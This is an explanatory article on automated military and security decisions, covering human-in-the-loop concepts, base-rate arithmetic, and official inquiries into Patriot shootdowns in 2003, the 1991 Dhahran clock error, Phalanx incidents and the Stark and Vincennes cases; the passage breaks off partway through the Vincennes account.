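# Automated Military and Security Decisions: Documented Errors and the Case for Human Control

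## What it means to automate a decision to use force

Automating a decision to use force means giving a machine one or more of the steps between detecting an object and attacking it. Armed forces have done this since the Second World War, when Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory invented the Mark 56, the first automatic air-defence system. At least 89 countries had automatic air defences by 2017, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Militaries also use drones that find their own targets and programs that propose targets to a headquarters. Police forces, border agencies and schools use related software to flag people and objects.

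Some of these systems have contributed to unintended deaths. A machine acted alone in few of those cases, so an account of any of them has to begin with which person or machine performed each step.

An automated decision system turns data into a classification, a recommendation or an action, using either fixed rules or a model trained on examples. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines the term in almost the same way. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence used a narrower definition, reserving the term for systems able to understand a commander's higher-level intent. None of the air-defence weapons described below would meet that definition. A decision-support system recommends or ranks options, such as targets, and leaves the decision to a person.

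### Five steps from detection to attack

A decision to use force has five basic stages, each of which a person or a machine can perform: detecting an object; identifying it as hostile, friendly, civilian or unknown; selecting it as a target; approving the attack; and carrying it out. Real procedures have more stages, but these five are enough to compare very different systems.

| Step | Phalanx gun | Patriot missile battery | Harpy drone | Target-recommendation program |
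|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine, from data that sensors and people supply |
| Identify | Machine | Operator or machine, depending on the mode | Machine | Machine proposes, people may check |
| Select | Machine | Machine ranks; operator chooses in semi-automatic mode | Machine | Machine ranks, person chooses |
| Approve | Nobody at the time; operator can abort | Operator in semi-automatic mode; nobody in automatic mode, though an operator can halt | Nobody after launch | Person |
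| Attack | Machine | Machine, after launch | Machine | People, with a separate weapon |

The Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that serves as a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. Before the gun engages an object, its computer applies three preset tests: whether the object is coming closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed falls between two limits, which the crew can adjust. These tests do not identify the object, and guns of this class seldom carry IFF (identification friend or foe), the radio exchange by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly. SIPRI found little published detail on how navies run such guns, but assumed that they normally fire by themselves while an operator watches. In effect, the crew approves every attack in advance by switching the gun on.

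The Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, defends a large area against aircraft and missiles. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes its separate modes for identifying targets and engaging them. In manual identification, an operator labels each radar track as friend, unknown or hostile from its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal. In automatic identification, the computer assigns the label from the same data. In the semi-automatic engagement mode, the computer ranks the threatening targets and an operator orders each launch. In the automatic engagement mode, the computer launches against anything that meets the set parameters unless an operator stops it. Under a later Army manual, summarised in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, crews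 may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but typically leave ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radars) to the automatic mode.

Since the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters without further human action once people launch it. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the American law and policy journal Just Security, the Harpy is arguably an autonomous weapon under the US definition. The article adds that Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, reportedly uses AI to select and engage a wider range of targets without a radio link. According to *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the peace organisation PAX, the essential feature of such weapons is that they can apply force for a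 period after deployment without anyone's direct approval. The person who launched the weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where.

A target-recommendation program sifts intelligence, flags or ranks possible targets, and passes them to people who approve an attack and carry it out by other means. The program has no weapon attached, but it can determine which people and buildings a commander considers. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced AI-enabled tools for battle management, decision support and targeting, and its chief digital and AI officer said that human judgement would stay "at the center of every targeting decision", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The US directive on autonomy exempts systems that are not weapon systems, and it is unclear how its categories apply to a program that only plans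 and recommends.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for these arrangements describes a person's position relative to a "loop" of machine decisions. A human is in the loop if a person must approve each action, on the loop if a person can stop an action already under way, and out of the loop if nobody plays a part once the machine is running. A Patriot battery has a human in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. The Pentagon's terms match these only roughly. Its "semi-autonomous" weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected, which corresponds to a human in the loop. Its "operator-supervised" weapons have a human on the loop, but the Pentagon still classes them as autonomous.

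Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon revised its unpublished targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine now anticipates a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring, which would shift humans from being in the loop to being on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

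Neither label fixes how much a person can change, partly because it may describe a setting that the weapon's users can alter. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves, as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must in practice make the final decision on each attack, which puts a human in the loop. Just Security concludes that the choice to let a weapon act alone matters as much as its technical ability to do so.

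Time also limits an operator's veto. Britain's Rapier air-defence system takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, so an operator has at most six seconds to notice the track, doubt the computer's label, find a reason for the doubt and press a button. Information matters as much, because an approver at the fourth step works with the results of the first three. On the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system, crews can activate a function that removes radar tracks from the display if they meet preset criteria for false tracks, such as weather clutter. This spares the crew a great deal of noise, but nobody can object if the function removes a real track by mistake.

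How people use the time and information they have depends on their training and habits. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to do nothing because it gave no warning, can make human approval a formality. Kahn and colleagues quote one researcher who says that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system". They also show that Aegis and Patriot have nearly the same automatic functions, but the Navy has trained its Aegis crews to rely on their own judgement, while the Army trained its Patriot crews to trust the machine.

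People who are out of the loop at the moment of attack may still have shaped the outcome earlier. Air-defence crews, for example, enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft so that the computer attacks only inside safe zones. It is unclear how long such preparation stays valid. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered and the formation the commander selected no longer exists. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and deliberately leaves the level unspecified. Many campaigners demand "meaningful human control", but states disagree about what that term means.

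### Fixed rules and learned models

Most of the older cases involve systems that follow fixed rules. The simplest is the landmine, which the US directive exempts. It detonates if the weight on it lies between two values. An air-defence computer works through more conditions, but engineers wrote those too, and SIPRI found that the operating principle had not changed since the Mark 56. When such a system makes an error, investigators can compare the rule with the recorded data and find the condition that the object met. Errors usually arise in situations that the engineers did not foresee or judged too rare to matter.

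A learned system is built from many examples rather than from such a list. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels that people gave the examples. It can then recognise things that no one could capture in a rule, such as a tank under trees, but it can also make errors very unlike a person's. In early experiments that SIPRI reviewed, researchers imperceptibly changed a photograph of a lion, and the software labelled it a library. Other researchers produced images that were meaningless to people but that software identified as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but it still depends on data. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research whom Brookings quotes, argues that a battlefield will always be more varied than the sample used to build and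 test a system.

Many autonomous weapons use no AI, as the Turkish outlet Anews noted in a 2026 explainer, and a single weapon can combine a trained classifier with fixed rules about when to fire. The older cases are therefore poor evidence about how a trained model fails, but they are good evidence about crews, displays and time pressure, which new software does not eliminate.

### False alarms and the base rate

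Any system that sorts threats from harmless objects can produce false positives, where it treats a harmless object or person as a threat, and false negatives, where it fails to recognise a real threat. Adjusting a given system to reduce one kind of error generally increases the other. For example, a Phalanx set to engage targets across a wider range of speeds will catch more missiles but also more objects that are not missiles. The Pentagon's directive accepts this trade-off, since a weapon that never fired would avoid false positives but be useless. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives.

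Missing data makes the choice harder. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system can confirm only that an aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, an aircraft with a broken transponder, or a civilian airliner without military equipment. A 1991 US Navy training manual told Aegis crews that the IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning, but also that they must assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it had not replied correctly.

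How often an alarm is right depends on more than the quality of the machine. It also depends on the base rate, the share of real threats among everything the system observes. Let p be that share, s the detection rate (the share of real threats that set off an alarm) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless objects that do so). The probability that an alarm marks a real threat is then

P(threat | alarm) = s·p / (s·p + f·(1−p))

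The numerator counts the true alarms and the denominator counts all alarms, each as a share of everything observed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system observes 10,000 objects, of which 10 are threats (p = 0.001). It detects 90 per cent of threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless objects. It would raise 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms (9 in 109) would be real. A crew that fired at every alarm would attack about 11 harmless objects for each real threat. If half of the 10,000 objects were threats, about 99 per cent of the same system's alarms would be real.

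In the first case, even perfect detection (s = 100 per cent) would raise the figure only to 9 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold instead, to one in a thousand, would raise it to 47 per cent. When threats are rare, the false-alarm rate must therefore be extremely low. Threats can be very rare. US Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003, for example, faced about 4,000 friendly aircraft sorties for every enemy missile attack.

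The same arithmetic can measure the value of human approval. Suppose a person checks each of the 109 alarms against separate evidence, as accurately as the machine and with errors unrelated to the machine's. The person confirms about 8 of the 9 real threats and 1 of the 100 false ones, so a confirmed alarm is right 89 per cent of the time. If the person merely agrees with the screen, the figure stays at 8 per cent, though both arrangements have a human in the loop. In war, all of these quantities change. Weather, jamming and decoys affect s and f, and nobody knows p until afterwards.

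### Kinds of evidence

Few public sources contain the numbers needed for this formula. Official investigators can examine logs and question witnesses, and at their best they explain step by step how one event happened. But they cannot give an error rate, because nobody investigates the thousands of engagements that went as intended. The archives of nuclear warning systems include a series of false alarms, but only those that officials noticed, recorded and released.

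Experimenters can count every error, including how often people follow wrong advice, and can change one condition at a time. But the error rates they measure apply to artificial tasks in which nobody dies, and simulated crises have the same weakness. Police and school systems provide error rates measured in real use, but the mix of threats and harmless objects they encounter may be nothing like a battlefield's.

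The main sources on current wars are press and UN reports. Journalists often rely on unnamed sources or on documents that readers cannot inspect, and public information does not always establish how much people were involved in a given attack. Official reviews of weapons still in development are rare. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes one that the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, published in October 2026. The office surveyed ten officials who worked on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, and without records from actual use nobody can calculate its detection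 and false-alarm rates in the field.

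## Official inquiries into air-defence weapons that fired automatically

US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. British and American boards investigated, a Pentagon advisory panel reviewed the missile's performance in the war, and Army psychologists studied why the crews had trusted their screens. Much of this work is secret, but the published summaries show, at least for the Tornado, what the computer did and what people did.

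### The British Tornado

The most complete account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force (RAF) board of inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado was flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the jet. The battery's computer used criteria to recognise anti-radiation missiles, including their flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. The Tornado's flight profile met the criteria as it began its descent, and it did not answer the battery's IFF query. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards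 them and launched. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

By this account, the computer identified the aircraft and people fired. The battery's main task was to protect ground troops from missiles, but its rules of engagement also allowed it to fire in self-defence, and the crew followed those rules. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board thought the rules were too weak to stop a crew from attacking a misidentified friendly aircraft.

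Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The board put it at about one minute. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, put it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Neither explains how the interval was measured, and the two may have counted from different moments. The difference matters because the board also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, since the aircraft's flight path was changing. Waiting a little was a realistic option if the crew had a minute, but hardly one if they had less than ten seconds and an apparent missile was closing on the battery.

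The missing IFF reply had causes in both the Tornado and the battery. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, an encrypted IFF mode, worked throughout, but the Tornado's did not respond. The board thought a power failure was the most likely reason, and found that some failures of this kind gave the aircrew no warning. Ground staff had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and an RAF missile unit that routinely checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. However, there is no firm evidence that the Tornado replied to any query during the mission. Every coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. But the codes would not have helped if a power failure had disabled every mode on the Tornado.

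The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still in transit from the United States. The crew therefore contacted their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board believed that a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The board also found that, long before that night, engineers had set very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The engineers had based the criteria on the many types of missile available worldwide, but the board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, given what Iraq was known to have. In training, the crew had practised recognising generic threats but not spotting false alarms.

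The American and British findings on this case, the best documented of the group, differ mainly in emphasis. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, while the British board listed eight contributory factors, including aircraft routes planned without regard to the positions of the Patriot batteries. Press accounts diverge further. An article reposted by the AI Incident Database calls the Patriot crew inexperienced, whereas the board described them as fully trained. Unnamed Army sources told the Texas television reporter Robert Riggs that the screen had shown a cruise missile (*Blue On Blue*, 2004). The board's version deserves more weight on both points because the board had the physical evidence and the witnesses.

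### The US Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the computer could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, named Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

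On 2 April 2003 White's F/A-18 and another were flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk and were near Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the events from Central Command's summary. One Patriot battery identified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, did the same, and its crew decided that they and the unit they were defending were the target. Each report made the other units "increasingly confident" that they had all detected the same hostile missile. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

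Hawley describes the last step differently. In his version, the tactical director, who was the officer in charge at the command centre, wanted to prepare for an attack and said, "Bring your launchers to ready." He either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired at once. Riggs, citing unnamed sources, had reported much the same in early 2004, months before Central Command released its summary. Hawley had also read documents from the boards of inquiry and interviewed people who knew the system. His version is therefore more likely, though it contradicts the summary as the Post reported it.

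If he is right, nobody intended to fire at that moment. The standby arrangement was meant to restore human control, but a single order undid it while the tactical director apparently still thought he had a decision to make.

It is also uncertain what the computer was tracking. In its summary, Central Command treated the track as White's aircraft, as did Hawley in 2007. That would mean the computer misclassified a real aircraft. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference between radars, and that no object was there. The PAC-3, the newer type of Patriot interceptor, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, so on this account the seeker searched for a nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. Even a perfect IFF reply from White's jet might not have removed such a false track from the screen.

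The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the crews used the same kind of radar and the same software. John Pike of the research organisation GlobalSecurity told Riggs that each radar was reporting a separate track and that so many inputs would confuse the computer.

Riggs had travelled with the battalion before the invasion, and his reporting shows that its soldiers were familiar with false missile tracks. He was in its operations centre in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting at the crew not to shoot. Soldiers told him that they had nearly fired on a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had seen similar tracks, but the Army did not pass this on to units in Kuwait. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Douglas, 2003), an Army information paper, confirms that sites across the region failed to share what they knew about such anomalies.

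Riggs's sources also described crews who refused to believe their screens. A battery about 100 miles further south saw the other F/A-18's label change from unknown object to ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time than the battery near Karbala and held fire while they examined the flight data. One display could show whether a target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the forward battery's missiles had launched before anyone could check it. The next day, that same battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

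The evidence on this case is clearly weaker than on the Tornado. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, and the Post noted that the official summary does not explain why operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. The disciplinary consequences are also unclear. A Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted, while Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not abort the missile in flight. Both can be true if a senior officer rejected the recommendation. Hawley thought the reprimand undeserved and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias.

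### A substantial success with two friendly aircraft lost

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, assessed Patriot over the whole war and called its missile defence a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Other sensors observed eight of these interceptions well enough for the task force to count them as successes, and it judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

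That record covers only the defended areas. Central Command told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*) that Patriot crews did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. The magazine's publisher, the Arms Control Association, later noted that the Army's history did not fully explain why the system failed to target several missiles. Iraq's missiles were also slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight, although the task force thought their short range made them fairly demanding targets.

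The task force warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the shootdowns, but it identified three shortcomings. One was that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". This did not surprise the task force, because the same thing had happened in many training exercises. Its members were puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it.

The links between air-defence systems were also poor. Patriot batteries, Navy ships and radar aircraft could not reliably combine their tracks, so a battery could end up operating largely alone. The final shortcoming was the Army's operating protocol for Patriot, which was "largely automatic" and relied on operators who had been trained to trust the software. The task force considered this suitable for heavy missile attacks, but the war involved nine enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. With up to 60 Patriot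 fire units deployed, their radars could have picked up friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. The task force recommended more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training.

Army researchers calculated from the same record that two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units during the war, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. Hawley reported in 2007 that Major General Michael Vane, then the commander at the Army's air-defence centre, had requested a study because of this rate.

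The figure is correct but easy to misread. It is the share of engagements that hit the wrong target, and does not directly measure how often Patriot misidentified an aircraft. There was roughly one shootdown for every 20,000 flights in the war. Because enemy missiles were so rare, even a single shootdown in 41,000 flights would have meant that 10 per cent of engagements were wrong. The figure also rests on only eleven engagements. If each is treated as an independent trial, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

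The figure also leaves out the computer errors that people caught. Riggs wrote of hundreds of false missile tracks, nearly all of which ended without a launch. The 18 per cent figure therefore greatly understates how often the software alone was wrong, and crews kept the number of deaths down by refusing to fire.

### Hawley and the crew that cannot intervene

Vane asked the researchers how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. They deliberately left the minute-by-minute reconstruction to the boards and looked for the decisions that had made the incidents likely.

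Their explanation begins with Patriot's automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s US system intended to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very few friendly objects fly there, but Patriot works lower down, among aircraft of every kind, where misidentification is much more likely. Operators could also do little more than switch the mode on, with few chances to influence what it did next. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

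In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step, so Patriot crews turned to the automatic mode, and the Army became convinced that it worked. That confidence rested partly on doubtful numbers. The project manager claimed success against 70 per cent of Iraqi Scuds, but *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that two principal documents did not support this. Over the following decade the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Several operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the developers assumed that operators would compensate, and no test checked whether they could.

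Hawley concludes from this history that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The crew may have the authority to refuse a launch, but if they have only practised routines and have never met a false track in training, they have no grounds to refuse. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

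The claim fits the Tornado well, since the crew that shot it down saw a symbol, sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired, which is very nearly what the computer would have done by itself. But it doesn't explain the wider war as well. The officers who held fire after White's death belonged to the same force and presumably had much the same training, but they had more time or had just learned to doubt their screens. So training cannot be the only reason some crews intervene and others do not. Hawley would probably not object, because he goes further in the same essay and says he no longer knows what adequate training for such a job would be, since people are very poor at watching a reliable machine for long periods and then taking over within seconds.

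His evidence has limits. The study was done with hindsight after two disasters, and Hawley had a position to defend because he had warned the Army about this danger in an unpublished paper in 1992. But a warning written eleven years in advance is better evidence than an explanation constructed afterwards, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything". Hawley does not oppose all automation. He thinks a mass attack by ballistic missiles would overwhelm crews who tried to approve each shot.

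The response to the loss of the F/A-18 in Iraq shows that caution can weaken missile defence. The Air Force withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley judged that the order took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft, and luckily there were no more Iraqi missiles for it to stop.

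### Dhahran, 1991: the missile that never appeared as a target

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery was on duty nearby, but no Patriot was fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. This was a false negative, the opposite of the errors in 2003.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the weapon's control computer. When a Patriot radar first detects an object, the computer uses the object's speed and the time to predict where it will appear next, and the radar then searches a small window around that point. If the window is in the wrong place, the radar finds nothing and the computer does not confirm the target. GAO found that the calculation became less accurate the longer the system ran. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, long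 enough for the error to put the window in the wrong place.

The error came from a rounding problem. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by one tenth to obtain seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary numbers, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer cut off the digits that did not fit. Each tick therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million ticks, so

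clock error = 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.343 s

Bad.Technology's *Patriot Missile Floating-Point Bug Misses Incoming Scud, 28 US Soldiers Killed* repeats the usual published figures of a 0.3433-second clock error and a window displaced by 687 metres. These imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second, which is reasonable for a Scud. The displacement grows in proportion to running time, so after eight hours it would have been only about 55 metres. A restart would have reset the clock to zero.

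The operators could not have corrected this through better judgement, because the computer showed them no target to reject. Those who knew about the drift could have prevented the failure by ordering regular restarts or issuing a correction sooner. GAO noted that Patriot had never before defended against a Scud and that nobody had expected it to run continuously for so long.

The evidence for the software fault is strong because the auditors identified the error in the calculation, and the arithmetic reproduces its size. It is less certain that working software would have saved the 28 soldiers. The battery would have had a target to fire at, but the chance of a hit is unknown because the 70 per cent claim is disputed.

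### Accidents with automatic guns

There is much less public evidence on automatic guns. In October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, an Oerlikon 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun fired out of control and killed nine soldiers. A computer can aim guns of this type, and early press reports suggested a possible software fault. The South African military later blamed a mechanical failure. If that is right, the accident involved no automated decision. The case is weak evidence for any claim about autonomous weapons, although writers on the subject often cite it.

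Two incidents with the Phalanx naval gun caused no deaths. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the US frigate Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at chaff, metal strips that ships release to confuse enemy radars. The battleship Missouri had released the chaff, and several rounds hit the battleship. In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators blamed an officer who gave the order to fire while the aircraft was still within the gun's range. The outcomes are well established, but far less is public about the guns' settings and what their crews saw, so these cases can illustrate a type of error but not show how common it is.

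### Do such accidents begin in procurement?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that most explanations of military accidents start too late. He contrasts his own theory with two older ones. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are very complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one fault quickly sets off others. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations argue that some institutions, such as the crews of nuclear submarines, avoid accidents by deferring to expertise and learning from small failures. Ding objects that both theories focus on what armed forces do once they have the software. By then contractors have settled the basic design, often after a linear process in which the soldiers who will use it have no say until the final tests. The design may then confuse its operators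 or contain flaws that appear only in ordinary use.

Dhahran is Ding's clearest example. The fault was simple and well understood, not the unforeseeable interaction that Perrow had in mind. Technical specialists had already written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not believe that crews would run the computer for so long without a restart. Ding attributes this to the distance between the Army's users and Raytheon's programmers. A better-organised army might have prevented the failure just as well with a standing order to restart the computer every few hours, but it would have needed to know about the drift first, so the distance between users and programmers would still have mattered.

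The Tornado case partly supports Ding. The criteria that a descending jet could meet were in the computer before the war, and the Army already knew from its own tests that Patriot misclassified tracks. However, most of the board's eight factors have little to do with software development. The aircraft's transponder had failed, the battery's radios were still in transit from America, and planners had routed aircraft without regard to the missiles below. The board thought that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, and that a short delay probably would have too. The criteria were therefore one of several conditions that had to occur together. It is also unclear how much the Army could have narrowed the criteria itself. Douglas complained that Patriot units knew very little about the data tables loaded at start-up and how they affected the air battle, so some of the fault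 may lie in settings that users could have changed.

The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to explain with any one theory. The all-or-nothing automatic mode dates from the original design, as Ding would expect. But the tactical director was caught out by the standby rule, which commanders had improvised in the ten days since the Tornado's loss. This safety measure combined with the old setting to cause a launch that nobody had ordered, which is close to Perrow's idea of a normal accident. Hawley calls both shootdowns normal accidents, although he also complains, much like Ding, that the Pentagon's linear way of developing weapons leaves no room to correct a bad concept.

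A more general problem for the theory is that the batteries that held fire ran the same software as the one that killed White. Software development therefore cannot explain why one crew fired and another did not. The Patriot evidence does support the narrower claim that software development can explain why every crew kept facing false missiles. The gun accidents add little support. If a broken part caused the Oerlikon accident, the theory would not apply to it, and on the Yugiri the decisive error was an officer's order.

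The Army tested the theory again after the war, when it rewrote much of Patriot's software to correct the problems seen in Iraq. In the 2006 operational test, which Hawley's team observed, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and Army evaluators concluded that the new version required more of its operators than existing training could provide. Those who requested the software's release to units mostly ignored these results.

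## Official inquiries into errors that people made

Patriot's shootdowns would be easier to judge alongside a record of similar decisions that people made without an automatic mode. No clean record exists, because modern crews get nearly all their information from machines. The closest substitute is a set of cases in which a person chose to attack the wrong target, or a crew had an automatic weapon and did not switch it on.

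### USS Stark, 1987: a gun on standby

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the US frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 sailors. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx gun on standby. They had followed the jet on radar but did not expect Iraq, which was fighting Iran, to attack an American ship. A lookout saw the first missile only moments before it struck. The crew's failure to recognize the threat was a false negative, and the Navy held the captain responsible.

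The case is a weaker argument for leaving such guns on automatic than it first appears. Automatic mode might have achieved nothing unless the ship had also turned, because the Phalanx stood near the stern and the ship's own superstructure blocked it from firing in the direction the missiles came from. It would also have risked hitting other ships in a crowded shipping lane, as the Jarrett's Phalanx hit the Missouri in 1991.

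The deaths of the Stark's sailors led to new rules of engagement for Navy captains. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), commanders no longer had to wait for an attacker to shoot first, and they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, listed the memory of the Stark among the reasons another captain fired on an airliner 14 months after the sailors' deaths.

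### USS Vincennes, 1988: correct data and a false report

Fogarty's team had an advantage over the boards that studied the Patriot shootdowns because it could check the crew's memories against recorded data. Computers on the cruiser Vincennes had recorded the Aegis system's data on each aircraft and most operators' button presses. The tapes did not show what the captain and his two senior officers did at their own displays, and the team had neither the airliner's flight recorder nor its wreckage.

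On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. One of its guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. At 10.17 local time, 27 minutes late, Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military traffic. It climbed normally inside its air corridor towards Dubai. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes hit it, killing all 290 people on board.

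An operator first labelled the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy". The crew then gave it a more specific label because they misread an IFF signal. Military and civilian aircraft both answer in Mode 3, but only military aircraft answer in Mode 2, and the Airbus was sending only Mode 3. The ship's identification supervisor queried it with a unit that listened for replies from a chosen distance. He had set the distance to Bandar Abbas and had to adjust it by hand to follow the aircraft. He left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds, and the unit picked up a Mode 2 reply with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, because atmospheric conditions that day were carrying signals unusually far.

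The supervisor announced an F-14, and a colleague labeled the track as one on a large shared screen. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge the remark, but the label stayed. Rogers told his superiors he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached that distance, he waited because the ship had detected no military radar signals from it.

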